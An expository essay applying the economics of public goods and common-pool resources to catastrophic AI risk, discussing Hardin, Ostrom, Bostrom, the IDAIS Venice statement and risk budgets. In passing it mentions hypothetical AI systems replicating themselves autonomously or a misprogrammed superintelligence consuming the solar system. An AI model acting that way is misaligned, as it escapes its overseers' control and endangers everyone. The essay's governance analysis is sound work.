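# Is Catastrophic AI Risk a Common-Pool Resource, a Public Good or a Shared Bad?

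## The four kinds of goods and what about AI risk could be classified

Economists classify goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and how much one person's use leaves less for others. A good here is anything people value, so clean air and national defence count as well as bread and shoes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have recently applied this scheme to the catastrophes that the most capable AI systems might cause. Some call protection from these catastrophes a global public good. Gardels used the phrase in the title of *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, his account of a meeting in Venice between Chinese and Western AI scientists. Others describe a limited amount of danger that AI developers jointly use up, or a harm that developers impose on everyone else.

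The label matters because it helps predict what will go wrong. People tend to contribute too little to a public good and take too much from a common-pool resource such as a fishery. According to *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2020), the Bloomington school (the political economists who gathered around Elinor and Vincent Ostrom at Indiana University) starts every analysis with the nature of the good, because it drives the choice of institutions that could supply the good. They see little use in arguing about markets and governments before settling this point.

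### Two tests and four cells

Excludability is how feasible it is to keep someone from using or benefiting from a good. A baker can withhold bread from people who don't pay, but an army that deters an invasion also protects people who evade taxes. Subtractability, which most textbooks call rivalry, is how much one party's use reduces what is left for others. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of goods, shown here with one example each.

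| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves others as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| **Hard to keep people out** | Common-pool resource: an ocean fishery | Public good: national defence |
| **Easy to keep people out** | Private good: a loaf of bread | Club good, or toll good: a film in a half-empty cinema |

A film in a cinema is a club good only while there are empty seats. Once the cinema is full, each additional viewer would take someone else's place, so the film becomes a private good. Many goods change in this way, so the tests are better treated as matters of degree than as yes-or-no questions.

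Cole and McGinnis give the usual history of the table in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School of Political Economy*. Paul Samuelson separated public from private goods in 1954, James Buchanan added the club good in 1965, and Vincent and Elinor Ostrom filled the remaining cell with the common-pool resource in 1977. The Ostroms also preferred "subtractability" to "rivalry", treated both tests as ranging from low to high, and renamed club goods "toll goods" because small public bodies, as well as private clubs, provide many of them.

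Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* corrects the Samuelson part of this history. It shows that Samuelson's 1954 paper relied on subtractability alone, defining a collective good as one where each person's consumption meant "no subtraction from any other individual's consumption". Whether a seller could keep anyone out played no part in the definition. Richard Musgrave insisted on exclusion, and he first defined public goods by both tests in a paper published in 1969. The table goes back to a 1973 textbook by Musgrave and his wife Peggy.

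Samuelson and Musgrave disagreed for years about whether subtractability or excludability mattered more, and their examples are still the easiest way to see why there are two tests. In 1955 Samuelson gave an outdoor circus as an example of a public good. Musgrave objected in a 1959 book that many people can watch the same circus, yet the owner can cover his costs by selling tickets, so joint enjoyment alone gives the state no reason to step in. Samuelson answered with the example of an uncrowded road, in a draft criticism of the book that he never published. He granted that a toll collector could be put on the road, but argued that turning away a driver whose trip makes nobody worse off is a waste, however easy the gate is to build. By 1971 Musgrave had come to think that subtractability was the more basic test where both tests gave the same answer. But he had also found a case where they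 gave different answers: an orchard whose blossom feeds the neighbours' bees. The nectar runs out, and the farmer cannot keep the bees off it. These two features make it a common-pool resource, a category the Ostroms named eight years later.

Critics noticed early on that real public services rarely fit one category exactly. Hammond, in *The Economist as Social Physician*, recounts Stephen Enke's 1955 objection that a citizen gets better service from highways, hospitals, libraries, police and fire protection when others don't use them. Samuelson conceded the point, saying that his pure public good and pure private good were extremes and that most government activity blended the two.

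A good's classification also depends on social arrangements, not only on its physical nature. Caparrós and Finus's *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology* distinguishes technical excludability, which depends on the good itself and on devices such as fences and sensors, from socially constructed excludability, which depends on the property rights a society sets up and enforces. For example, anyone can fish in an unowned lake until a licensing office and a warden restrict access. (Besides excludability and rivalry, the paper adds a third feature, the rule by which separate contributions combine into a total, which matters a good deal for AI.) *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* goes further and disputes the habit of treating either excludability or rivalry as a fixed property of the good. The classification also depends on whom one counts. In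 the orthodox definition, as *Pure and Impure Public Goods* puts it, a pure public good is equally available to all members of "the relevant community". That community may be a street or a nation, but for a catastrophe that could reach every country, it is everyone.

### The stock, and what people take from it

A common-pool resource consists of a resource system, which is the stock that lasts from year to year, and the resource units that people take from it. Cole and McGinnis use the fishery as the clearest case, where the fish still swimming are part of the stock and become units when they are caught. A caught fish is a private good, since its owner can lock it in a freezer and only one household can eat it. But nobody owns a fish until it is caught. A fisher who leaves one in the water to breed has no claim on it or its offspring, so the only way to secure it is to catch it. The stock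 shrinks when fish are caught faster than they are replaced, and how soon that happens depends on the number of boats and their equipment as well as on the biology of the fish.

Users can take too many units of a resource, or they can neglect the system that yields them. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes the task of governance as aligning use and provision so that the resource is neither overused nor under-maintained. In an irrigation canal, the water is the unit, and a farmer near the head of the canal who floods his field leaves less for the farmers below. The canal is the system, and it silts up unless someone digs it out every year. Even a village that rations its water perfectly could lose its harvest if nobody does this. The digging benefits every farmer along the canal, including those who didn't help dig. So the water is subtractable,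 while a clear channel is much more like a public good, at least among the farmers it serves.

The distinction helps test any claim that something new is a common-pool resource. Anyone who makes the claim should be able to identify the stock and its units, and say who takes the units and whether the stock grows back.

### Hardin's pasture

The best-known example of a common-pool resource comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years* (Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello, 2019) reprints the passage that made the essay famous, in which Hardin asks readers to "picture a pasture open to all". A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, a gain of close to +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman therefore keeps adding animals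 until the pasture fails. Hardin saw two solutions, government regulation and private property. His real subject was population growth, and he used the pasture to argue that governments should limit births, though later writers on the commons mostly forgot this purpose.

Taken literally, Hardin's figures don't lead to the ruin he predicts. If an extra animal brings in 1 and does 1 worth of damage in total, the herders as a group break even. Ruin requires the damage to exceed the gain. The table therefore uses different figures for two herders, A and B. An extra animal is worth 4 to its owner and does 6 worth of damage, split equally between them. The table shows how much each herder gains or loses compared with a pasture where neither adds an animal.

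| | B holds back | B adds an animal |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +1 |
| **A adds an animal** | A: +1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by adding an animal whether B holds back (+1 rather than 0) or adds one too (−2 rather than −3). The same is true for B, so both add an animal and end up at −2, when they could both have had 0 by holding back. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

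The same reasoning works for any number of herders. Write *g* for the owner's gain from an extra animal, *d* for the total damage and *n* for the number of herders who share the damage equally. A self-interested herder adds the animal when *g* is larger than *d*/*n*, his own share of the damage. The group loses when *d* is larger than *g*. The dilemma therefore exists whenever

*d*/*n* < *g* < *d*.

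With two herders, the temptation persists until the damage reaches twice the gain, and with a hundred, until it reaches a hundred times the gain. Large groups can therefore do much more harm before the temptation ends. If a herder's own share of the damage were bigger than his gain, he would hold back out of self-interest, and there would be no dilemma to solve.

The 3 that B loses because of A's animal is an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who takes it. In *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, Albert and Hahnel quote the economist E. K. Hunt on the usual example, a factory whose smoke raises the chance of lung disease among the people downwind. Those people bear the added risk whether or not they fall ill. Hunt's larger point was that most everyday production and consumption has side effects of this kind. Calling something an externality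 therefore tells us fairly little about it until we know how large the effect is and who bears it.

Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions while contributing less oneself. When many people pay for a shared service, one person can pay less without noticeably shrinking the service or provoking the others to retaliate. If everyone notices this and pays less, the service declines. Desmarais-Tremblay traces the first clear statement of this argument in English to a footnote that Musgrave published in 1939. Buchanan brought the phrase "free rider" into public finance in 1964, and a year later Mancur Olson extended the argument to collective action in general.

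Overgrazing and free riding have the same structure. Suppose a day's digging at the silted canal costs a farmer 4 and produces a benefit of 6, which two farmers share equally. If both dig, each gains 2. If one digs alone, he loses 1 and his neighbour gains 3. If neither digs, both stay at 0. Each of these payoffs is 2 higher than the corresponding one in the pasture example. It is easy to see why "tragedy of the commons" has become, as Frischmann and colleagues complain, a catchphrase for free riding in general.

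Two situations can share a payoff table and still call for different remedies. Reducing the number of herders helps an overstocked pasture. Excluding people from a public good saves nothing, because their use leaves no less for others, and it may also remove people who could have helped fund it. Choosing a remedy therefore requires knowing whether the good is subtractable, as well as whether everyone is tempted to overuse it or contribute too little.

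### What Hardin got wrong

Frischmann and colleagues find two conceptual mistakes in the pasture story. The first is that Hardin confused a resource with the way people govern it. A pasture is a resource, while a commons is, strictly, an arrangement under which the members of a community share a resource on terms that the community sets. The same meadow could be a commons, a private estate or a national park without any physical change. Cole and McGinnis report that Elinor Ostrom constantly reminded her readers of this distinction, and that people still confuse the two.

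Hardin's other mistake was to treat a commons as open access. Under open access, nobody has the right to keep anyone else from using the resource. In a commons, the community owns the resource in some form, gives its members access under rules and can exclude outsiders. Hardin's "pasture open to all" was open access, and his conclusions apply at most to that case. Most historical commons were very different, and communities in medieval England and many other places managed shared land successfully for a very long time.

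The herders in the pasture story also never talk to one another, and neither do A and B in the payoff table. Frischmann and colleagues quote Ostrom's summary of laboratory experiments in which people draw from a shared pool for money. When the participants decide anonymously and alone, they overharvest, much as Hardin predicted. When they can talk face to face between rounds, they come close to the best harvest for the group, although standard game theory predicts that non-binding talk should change nothing. They discuss what they all ought to do and press one another to stick to it. Ostrom also compared real cases of local self-government from around the world and identified eight "design principles" that long-lasting arrangements tend to share.

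The dilemma is still real. Some of the communities Ostrom studied failed, though others succeeded, and her laboratory subjects overharvested when they could not talk to each other. But while we can identify the temptation people face from the type of good, we can't conclude from it that they will give in, or that only a government or a private owner can stop them.

### What "AI safety" can refer to

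Catastrophic frontier AI risk is the probability that the most capable general-purpose AI systems, or people who use them, will cause harm on the scale of a whole society or of humanity. Frontier developers are the organisations that train these systems. The definition excludes many real harms, such as a hiring program rejecting qualified applicants, because these harms are limited and societies can usually repair them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between today's narrow AI systems, which already have significant effects in particular fields, and advanced systems that could transform life altogether.

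Like the smoke from Hunt's factory, this risk is a probability, and people live under it before anything has happened. Several developers can add to it at once. Yet when people reach for the economists' table they are often not classifying the risk at all. "AI safety" is a loose phrase, and writers use it for at least five things:

- the absence of catastrophe, that is, the condition in which no AI system has done harm on such a scale;
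- safety knowledge, such as test methods, findings about how systems fail and techniques for preventing the failures;
- the total risk tolerated, a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe that all developers together may create;
- public trust, the willingness of citizens and governments to let companies go on building and selling AI;
- the scarce people and machines that safety work needs, including specialist researchers and computing hardware.

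Much of the disagreement about whether AI safety is a public good or a common-pool resource arises because people are classifying different items on this list. Blomquist and colleagues draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the idea of a public good helps with the challenges of advanced AI. Garrido-Merchán, who wants to treat AI as a commons, examines the data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy from which people build AI systems, and argues that each is subtractable in at least some respect. The two works share some terms, but a reader could accept both without contradiction because the first is mainly about an outcome and the second is mainly about inputs.

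A single item on the list can include more than one kind of good. Frischmann and colleagues class ideas as public goods because any number of people can use an idea without depleting it. The difficulty is getting anyone to invest in producing ideas that others can then use for free. Garrido-Merchán accepts that copying a dataset leaves the original intact, but points out that somebody has to document it, host it and defend its licence, and that this labour is limited. In ordinary speech, "safety knowledge" covers both a published method for testing whether an AI system will help to design a weapon and the team that keeps the test up to date. Copying the method leaves as much of it for everyone else, but time the team spends on one task is unavailable for another.

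Fire protection, one of Enke's examples from 1955, is a more familiar case of the same ambiguity. Everybody in a town benefits when it does not burn down, and any number of builders can use the knowledge that brick resists fire better than thatch. But a fire engine can only be at one house at a time. Evidence cannot settle whether "fire protection" is a public good unless we say which of these we mean. Cole and McGinnis point out that many combinations of different types of goods can coexist in any one policy setting, and this is very likely true of AI safety.

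## The case that AI safety is a global public good

People who call AI safety a global public good usually mean by "safety" the absence of catastrophe. If no AI system ever causes a disaster that affects all of humanity, everyone benefits, including people in countries that did nothing to prevent one. One person's safety from such a disaster also does not reduce anyone else's. This protection is therefore non-excludable and non-rival, which makes it a public good. The usual prediction for public goods is that the parties will together spend too little on them.

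### Bostrom and future generations

In 2002, before the AI systems that worry people today existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described reductions in existential risk as global public goods, which the market may undersupply. *Existential Risks* defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom's list of possible causes included nuclear war, engineered viruses and a badly programmed superintelligence, such as one that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device.

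Two features of existential risk make the shortage harder to correct than usual. First, Bostrom points out that nobody can learn from an existential disaster by trial and error, so people must pay for protection before they have seen what happens without it. By contrast, voters in a town that spends too little on flood defences can pay for higher walls after a flood. Second, many of the beneficiaries have not been born. Counting their welfare multiplies the harm by a factor that depends on how much we discount benefits in the distant future. Because future people can't vote, bargain or contribute, total spending could still be too small even if everyone alive paid what protection was worth to them personally.

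Bostrom later argued that there is a moral case for ranking existential risk reduction above every other global public good. That ranking relies on the premise that it would be an immense loss if future generations never existed, which many people reject. Classifying risk reduction as a global public good doesn't require this premise, because billions of living people share the benefit.

Bostrom also held that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. The public-good argument gives states a reason to agree on joint action, but overriding a state that refuses would need a further argument, for example that its conduct endangers others.

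The two tests fit extinction best, but many AI catastrophes would be what Bostrom calls endurable, meaning that humanity could eventually recover. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down power grids on several continents, a country that had spent heavily on protecting its own grid might escape the worst. Protection against such an attack is partly a national good, so a country has more reason to pay for it.

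### Five states and one safety measure

An example with invented figures illustrates the underprovision result. Suppose five states could set up a joint system to check that AI developers have the safeguards they claim. It would cost $10 billion a year and reduce the annual chance of a global AI catastrophe by one in a thousand. Each state's annual benefit is the loss it would suffer in a catastrophe multiplied by this reduction.

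| State | Loss in a catastrophe | Yearly benefit from the system | Gain or loss if it pays the whole cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 trillion | $6 billion | −$4 billion |
| B | $4 trillion | $4 billion | −$6 billion |
| C | $2 trillion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |
| D | $2 trillion | $2 billion | −$8 billion |
| E | $1 trillion | $1 billion | −$9 billion |

The system is worth $15 billion a year to the five states together, which is $5 billion more than it costs. Yet no state would pay for it alone. Adding up the benefits makes sense because safety isn't subtractable, meaning all five states enjoy the same reduction in risk at once.

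Write *b* for a state's own benefit and *c* for the cost. Self-interested states that act separately will leave a worthwhile measure unfunded whenever

largest single *b* < *c* < sum of all the *b*s.

In the example, 6 < 10 < 15.

The states could agree to share the cost. If each paid two-thirds of its benefit, A would contribute $4 billion and E about $0.67 billion, and all five would come out ahead. But E might notice that the system is worth $14 billion to the other four, so they would still gain by funding it without E. If they did, E would gain $1 billion instead of $0.33 billion. B, C and D can each reason the same way. But if B and C both stay out, the remaining three states would receive only $9 billion in benefits, which is less than the system costs, so they have no reason to go ahead. Only A can be sure that the system would fail without its money.

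Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to companies. A company that makes its AI systems safer pays for the work, while most of the benefit goes to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. They also describe a prisoner's dilemma between states, in which a government may hold back on safety because it fears that a rival would put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. The table leaves out the possibility that State A loses ground to B as well as $10 billion.

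### When one state pays for everyone

Mancur Olson described an exception to this pattern of free riding. He called a group "privileged" when a member has enough at stake to provide the good whatever the others do. Suppose a catastrophe would cost A $12 trillion instead of $6 trillion. The checking system would then be worth $12 billion a year to A, so A would pay the full $10 billion and still gain $2 billion. The other four states would receive $9 billion in benefits without paying.

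Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might play this part in AI safety. For example, a leading state could set and enforce standards mainly to serve its own interests and keep its technological lead, which would also make the rest of the world safer. This possibility is encouraging because it requires neither a treaty nor generosity.

But a privileged group can still have too little of the good. Suppose A could pay another $10 billion for a second measure that reduces the risk by half as much as the first. It would be worth $6 billion to A and $4.5 billion to the others. The total of $10.5 billion exceeds the cost, so the group should buy the measure, but A won't, because a large state stops paying when the next measure costs more than it is worth to that state alone.

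The exception also assumes that A can provide safety by paying for it. A rich state can pay for research and inspections, but if another state is training dangerous systems, that state has to stop doing so itself. Blomquist and colleagues add that great powers acting without coordination may provoke a race that undoes part of the good they supply. If A sets safety standards that also protect its lead, B may respond by trying harder to catch up.

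### Venice and Shanghai

The phrase "global public good" became prominent in discussions of AI safety in 2024. Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice that year for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) lists among the participants Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. In a consensus statement issued on 8 September, IDAIS (2024) asked states to recognise AI safety as a global public good.

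The scientists' stated reason was that the risks are global. This meets only part of the definition of a public good, since an ocean fishery can also be global and still run out of fish. The argument also requires that one country's safety not reduce another's. This is easy to show for the absence of catastrophe, so the omission only slightly weakens their argument.

Their recommendations, which Gardels reproduces, are more informative than the label, and two of them address underprovision. The scientists proposed a set of funds for independent research on safety and verification, which should eventually grow to a third of AI research and development spending. They also proposed an international body that would make states adopt minimum measures, such as registering advanced models, and could enforce them by making access to markets depend on compliance. This is a standard way to deter free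 riding, because countries can exclude a state from their markets even though they can't exclude it from the benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe.

The scientists wanted frontier developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, such as replicating themselves autonomously or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. According to the Chinese account of the meeting published by Tsinghua University, early international initiatives had shown that cooperation was possible despite geopolitical tension, but states needed to take larger steps.

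A group of Chinese researchers had used the phrase two months earlier in *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, a working report they released in July 2024 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the report treats the ability to govern AI as the public good, because countries can learn from one another's policies without using them up. It covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, and focuses less on catastrophe than the Venice statement does.

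At the same conference, officials also announced the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), which is separate from the working report. Its signatories call for global cooperation and for developing AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that hosted a forum during the conference, reports a narrower claim by Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. He argued there that third-party testers provide a public good that can lower companies' safety costs. This is truer of the testers' published methods than of their time, because hours spent testing one company's system can't be spent on another's.

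### Seven candidates for the public good

By the end of 2024, scientists, scholars and officials were using one phrase for several different things. Blomquist and fifteen co-authors, from institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, tried to sort them out in a paper published in March 2025. They intended it as a basis for further research and did not recommend specific policies. They collected seven descriptions of the public good. Three (human agency, a safety knowledge commons and beneficial AI systems) came from participants in a December 2024 workshop, and the others draw on earlier international statements.

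| Framing | What everyone would share | Examples of tools for supplying it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | AI systems that are safe and controllable | Safety assessments, emergency response |
| Scientific understanding | Knowledge of what AI can do and of its risks | Research networks, open science platforms |
| Governance capabilities | Effective systems for governing AI | Policy coordination, governance standards |
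| Development infrastructure | A fair capacity to develop AI | Training, shared technical resources |
| Human agency | Human autonomy and dignity | Human oversight, protection of rights |
| Safety knowledge commons | Collective expertise in AI safety | Collections of best practice, research tools |
| Beneficial AI systems | AI that serves humanity's interests | Public-interest development, benefit sharing |

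The last column reflects the paper's most useful distinction, between a public good and the tools that supply it. A stable climate is a public good, even though the wind turbines that help stabilise it are private goods. Similarly, Blomquist and colleagues accept that computing power, research funding and specialist staff are subtractable and easy to withhold, but argue that this doesn't affect how safety itself is classified. The scarcity of safety researchers is therefore no reason to deny that AI safety is a public good, because researchers are among the tools that supply it.

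The paper also divides AI safety into three levels. The technical level covers the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with shared tests and protocols. Unlike clean air, these are made by people and need constant maintenance. The knowledge level covers scientific understanding, which becomes more valuable as participation widens, although the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. The institutional level covers governance arrangements, such as procedures for responding to an accident. Any country can adopt such a procedure without weakening it for others, but it needs trained people to carry it out.

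Blomquist and colleagues apply the distinction between goods and tools inconsistently, and they accept that knowledge may be either. Their table lists development infrastructure as a good in itself, for example, but training resources and technical equipment look much more like tools. The framings that best pass both tests describe an outcome that people could enjoy or lose together, such as controllable AI systems or human agency. Framings that list the means to such an outcome often pass only one test or neither.

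The word "public" causes a second difficulty. In economics, it only describes a property of the good. Blomquist and colleagues also write that the framing would imply that safety knowledge and practices should be accessible to everyone, but this is a policy recommendation that doesn't follow from the classification. A description of how to disable a model's safeguards is easy to copy, and copying it leaves the original intact, yet most people would prefer its discoverer to keep it secret. States have another reason to hold back some of what they learn, because safety research overlaps with research that makes AI more capable.

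### The claim that AI itself is a public good

Many people also call AI systems themselves a global public good. In September 2024, 21 AI researchers and policy specialists signed the Manhattan Declaration at the United Nations General Assembly. According to Blomquist and colleagues, it promotes AI as a global public good that can help countries improve health and education. Supporters of this view want poorer countries to share in AI's benefits and fear a world divided into countries that have AI and countries that don't.

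AI systems fit the definition less well than safety does, because their owners can withhold them. A company can refuse to sell access to its model, and a government can stop exports of the chips that run it. Blomquist and colleagues argue that the Biden administration created such means of exclusion in January 2025, when it moved to restrict international transfers of AI technology. People who call AI a public good are therefore often saying that its owners ought to share it.

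The two claims can also lead to opposite policies. Someone who wants to spread AI's benefits may favour giving every country the most capable systems, while someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe may want fewer people to have them, at least until developers can show they are safe. A government can support both aims, but it has to say which comes first when they conflict.

The meanings can blur in Chinese usage. The Chinese phrase for a public good, *gonggong chanpin*, literally means "public product". Tsinghua University used it in the headline of its report on Venice, where it refers to safety. But in *中国为全球人工智能治理贡献智慧* ("China contributes wisdom to global AI governance"), a report on the 2024 Shanghai conference from the state-run news site Huanqiu, the public products are what China supplies to the world through its work on AI governance. This third meaning presents a country as a donor,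 whereas the economists' argument is about why countries contribute too little.

The donor's sense of "public good" is still in use. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes high-level central government backing for the 2025 World AI Conference, where Premier Li Qiang gave the opening remarks. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, was launched at the conference with support from national and city authorities. A year later, it listed "public goods" among the areas in which it had produced results, along with capacity building and ethical rules.

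Speakers at the 2025 conference also used the reasoning behind the safety claim, even where they didn't use the label. China Daily's *Global efforts on AI governance stressed* (2025) reports experts arguing that AI crosses borders and that no country can deal with its global risks alone. A state can accept this case for joint provision and still object to what it would have to give up. In an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang describe official Chinese pushback against calls to slow AI development. They find scepticism, though not rejection, among the country's technology and policy specialists, and similar reactions in the United States.

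### Who created the risk, and who should pay

The main political objection to the public-good framing is that it may lead people to demand too little of the most responsible parties. Blomquist and colleagues observe that people often, and with good reason, hold leading AI developers and their host states responsible for AI safety. If safety is treated as a global good that everyone should help to supply, those developers and states become only some contributors among many.

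The example of the five states shows how this happens. It treated the danger as given, like an approaching asteroid, and asked only who would pay for protection. Suppose instead that companies in A and B create almost all of the risk. A's contribution then looks less like a gift to the world and more like a factory owner fitting a filter to his own chimney. The sums are the same, but most people would no longer think it fair to ask E for money. (Whether A and B should also be liable for the harm they cause is a separate question.)

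Defenders can reply that classifying a good identifies who benefits from it but leaves open who should pay for it. A country can regard public safety as a public good and still send arsonists to prison. The Venice scientists both asked for international funds and put the burden of demonstrating safety on developers. Blomquist and colleagues likewise insist that broad cooperation must not reduce the accountability of the states and companies with the most power over the outcome.

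Blomquist and colleagues also suggest building protection from the bottom up, so that responsibility stays clear at each level. Nuclear safety began with national regulators, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led to improvements in the United States that later contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety developed similarly. These cases are good evidence that national rules can grow into global ones. But in nuclear and food safety much of the progress came after accidents, and Bostrom argued that nobody gets to learn from an existential disaster. The bottom-up route suits AI failures that are serious but limited. For the worst outcomes it works only if smaller accidents give enough warning, and Blomquist and colleagues caution that the time for correcting mistakes may run out once companies have deployed advanced systems.

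A related objection is that even when the benefit is shared fairly, the burden may not be. Suppose the five states split the $10 billion equally. Each pays $2 billion, so A gains $4 billion, C and D break even, and E, the poorest, ends up $1 billion worse off than with no agreement. Charging each state in proportion to its benefit would prevent that loss, but E would still be paying for a danger that others created.

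Critics of climate policy have made this complaint for decades. Blomquist and colleagues quote a sociological study reporting that rich countries have used more than three times their share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions safely, while the poorest tenth of the world's population has contributed less than 1 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions. A uniform duty to cut emissions would not account for this history. The United Nations climate convention therefore recognises "common but differentiated responsibilities", and a similar principle could require the countries that lead in AI to pay more for its safety.

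Besides costing money, safety rules may slow the spread of AI to countries that hope to grow richer by using it. One reply is that safe AI could eventually transform every economy, which would more than make up for the delay. Blomquist and colleagues find this insufficient, because a developing country can't justify giving up benefits now for a promise of abundance later. Without a say in the rules, it could lose access in the near term and influence in the long term. They propose including these countries in governance from the start and helping them build the necessary skills. This would address the complaint about influence, but it wouldn't settle how much of the burden any country should bear.

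Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating AI safety as a global public good could also discourage private investment and make free riding worse. If governments expect companies to share every advance in safety, a company that pays for the research will see its competitors get the results for free. Public funding would avoid this problem, because a company has no reason to hold back research that someone else has paid for, unless the results would also help a rival build a more capable system.

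Calling something a global public good may not raise much money for it, even if everyone accepts the label. Blomquist and colleagues cite a stable climate and protection from pandemics as established global public goods, yet fossil fuels still dominate energy supply, and poorer countries received too few vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic. Their open research questions include how much the language of global public goods has ever driven collective action.

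## The case that developers draw on a shared, limited amount of tolerable risk

In the public-good argument, people supply too little safety. Other writers argue that society will tolerate only a limited risk of catastrophe, called a risk budget, and that each developer who takes a risk leaves less of it for the others. If developers share one budget, it behaves like a common-pool resource, and they will be tempted to overuse it as Hardin's herders overgrazed the pasture.

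### Lighthouses and risky behaviour

The argument appears in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often write about AI risk. The discussion began with a short post, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons* ("x-risk" means existential risk). The post made the public-good argument and added that most people care more about their own safety than about a random stranger's.

One commenter agreed that some people would free ride but thought "tragedy of the commons" was the wrong name for the problem. People usually solve a commons problem by putting someone in charge of the resource to limit its use, often by charging a fee. The fee keeps out those who value the resource least and helps pay for its upkeep. The commenter thought that reducing existential risk was more like building a lighthouse. Ships can steer by the light without leaving less of it for others, and the keeper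 can't hide it from ships that haven't paid. It is hard to know how much to spend, because there is no market price to show how much people would pay to avoid the danger. Voluntary donations, which paid for many lighthouses, show only the minimum that people would give.

The reply was that the commenter had picked the wrong resource: "Xrisk mitigation isn't the resource; risky behavior is the resource." If one party behaves more riskily, another can take less risk before the total exceeds what society will accept.

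A further comment proposed a third candidate, existence, which is a public good. The money that pays for risk reduction is an ordinary private good. Permission to take risks was harder to classify, and the comment called it "difficult to model".

The lighthouse analogy is compatible with the risk budget, because it describes the benefit of safety while the budget describes how much more risk is tolerable. But only the risk budget requires the further assumption that there is a level of total risk society won't accept. Without such a level, one developer's risk-taking leaves others just as free to take risks.

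### Adding up separate risks

Suppose ten developers each create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and these chances are independent, so a disaster at one does not change the chance of a disaster at another. Each developer has a 99 per cent chance of causing no catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid one is 0.99 to the power of ten, or about 90.4 per cent, so the total risk is about 9.6 per cent.

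In general, if developer *i* creates a risk *p*ᵢ, then

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

For small risks, the total is close to the simple sum, which would be 10 per cent here. The gap widens as the numbers grow. A hundred developers at 1 per cent each create a total risk of about 63 per cent, not 100 per cent, because the simple sum counts a case more than once when several developers would each cause a disaster.

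Independence is a strong assumption. If all ten developers relied on the same safety technique, and it either worked for everyone or failed for everyone, the total risk would be 1 per cent. If no two developers could both cause a disaster, it would be 10 per cent. So even if we knew each developer's risk exactly, the total could lie anywhere between the largest single risk and the sum of them all. The formula also treats each developer's risk as fixed, although a race between developers could raise all of these risks.

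### When a budget can run out

Now suppose governments agree to keep the total risk at or below 5 per cent. If ten developers share this allowance equally, each may create a risk of about 0.51 per cent. If one takes 3 per cent, the other nine have to share what is left.

| Rule on total risk | What the first developer takes | What each of the other nine may take |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5% | 0.51% | 0.51% |
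| At most 5% | 3% | 0.23% |
| No limit | 3% | Whatever it likes |

With a ceiling, the first developer's extra risk cuts the others' allowance by more than half. In the last row, the first developer puts the others in greater danger but doesn't change what they are allowed to do.

A ceiling also has to be lower than the total risk developers want to take, or the room for risk beneath it will not be subtractable. If governments set the ceiling at 20 per cent and ten developers each wanted to take a 1 per cent risk, an eleventh could join them and raise the total from 9.6 to 10.5 per cent without displacing anyone.

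Climate change shows how one problem can fit two categories. A stable climate is a public good, but governments have also adopted temperature targets, which imply a limit on emissions. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, estimated that people could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Every tonne one country emits leaves a tonne less for the others. This carbon budget is a common-pool resource. It exists because governments chose a target of 1.5°C, and a target of 2°C would make it much larger.

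A risk budget is related to avoiding an AI catastrophe as a carbon budget is related to limiting warming. But carbon is easier to ration. Officials can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns, and they know fairly well how much warming a given total will cause. Nobody can inspect a laboratory and establish that it has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe rather than 0.1 per cent. A regulator could ration something easier to measure, such as computing power, but that is only loosely related to danger.

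People also disagree about whether there is anything to ration. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that herders can agree to fine whoever overgrazes because they all see the grass disappearing. If people can't agree which existential risks are real, a penalty may be politically impossible. Someone else added that self-interest can influence what people believe about a risk. When the dangers of smoking were still disputed, smokers and tobacco company employees were much less likely than others to believe in them. AI developers would have a similar reason to argue for a high ceiling on total risk, or to give low estimates of their own share of it.

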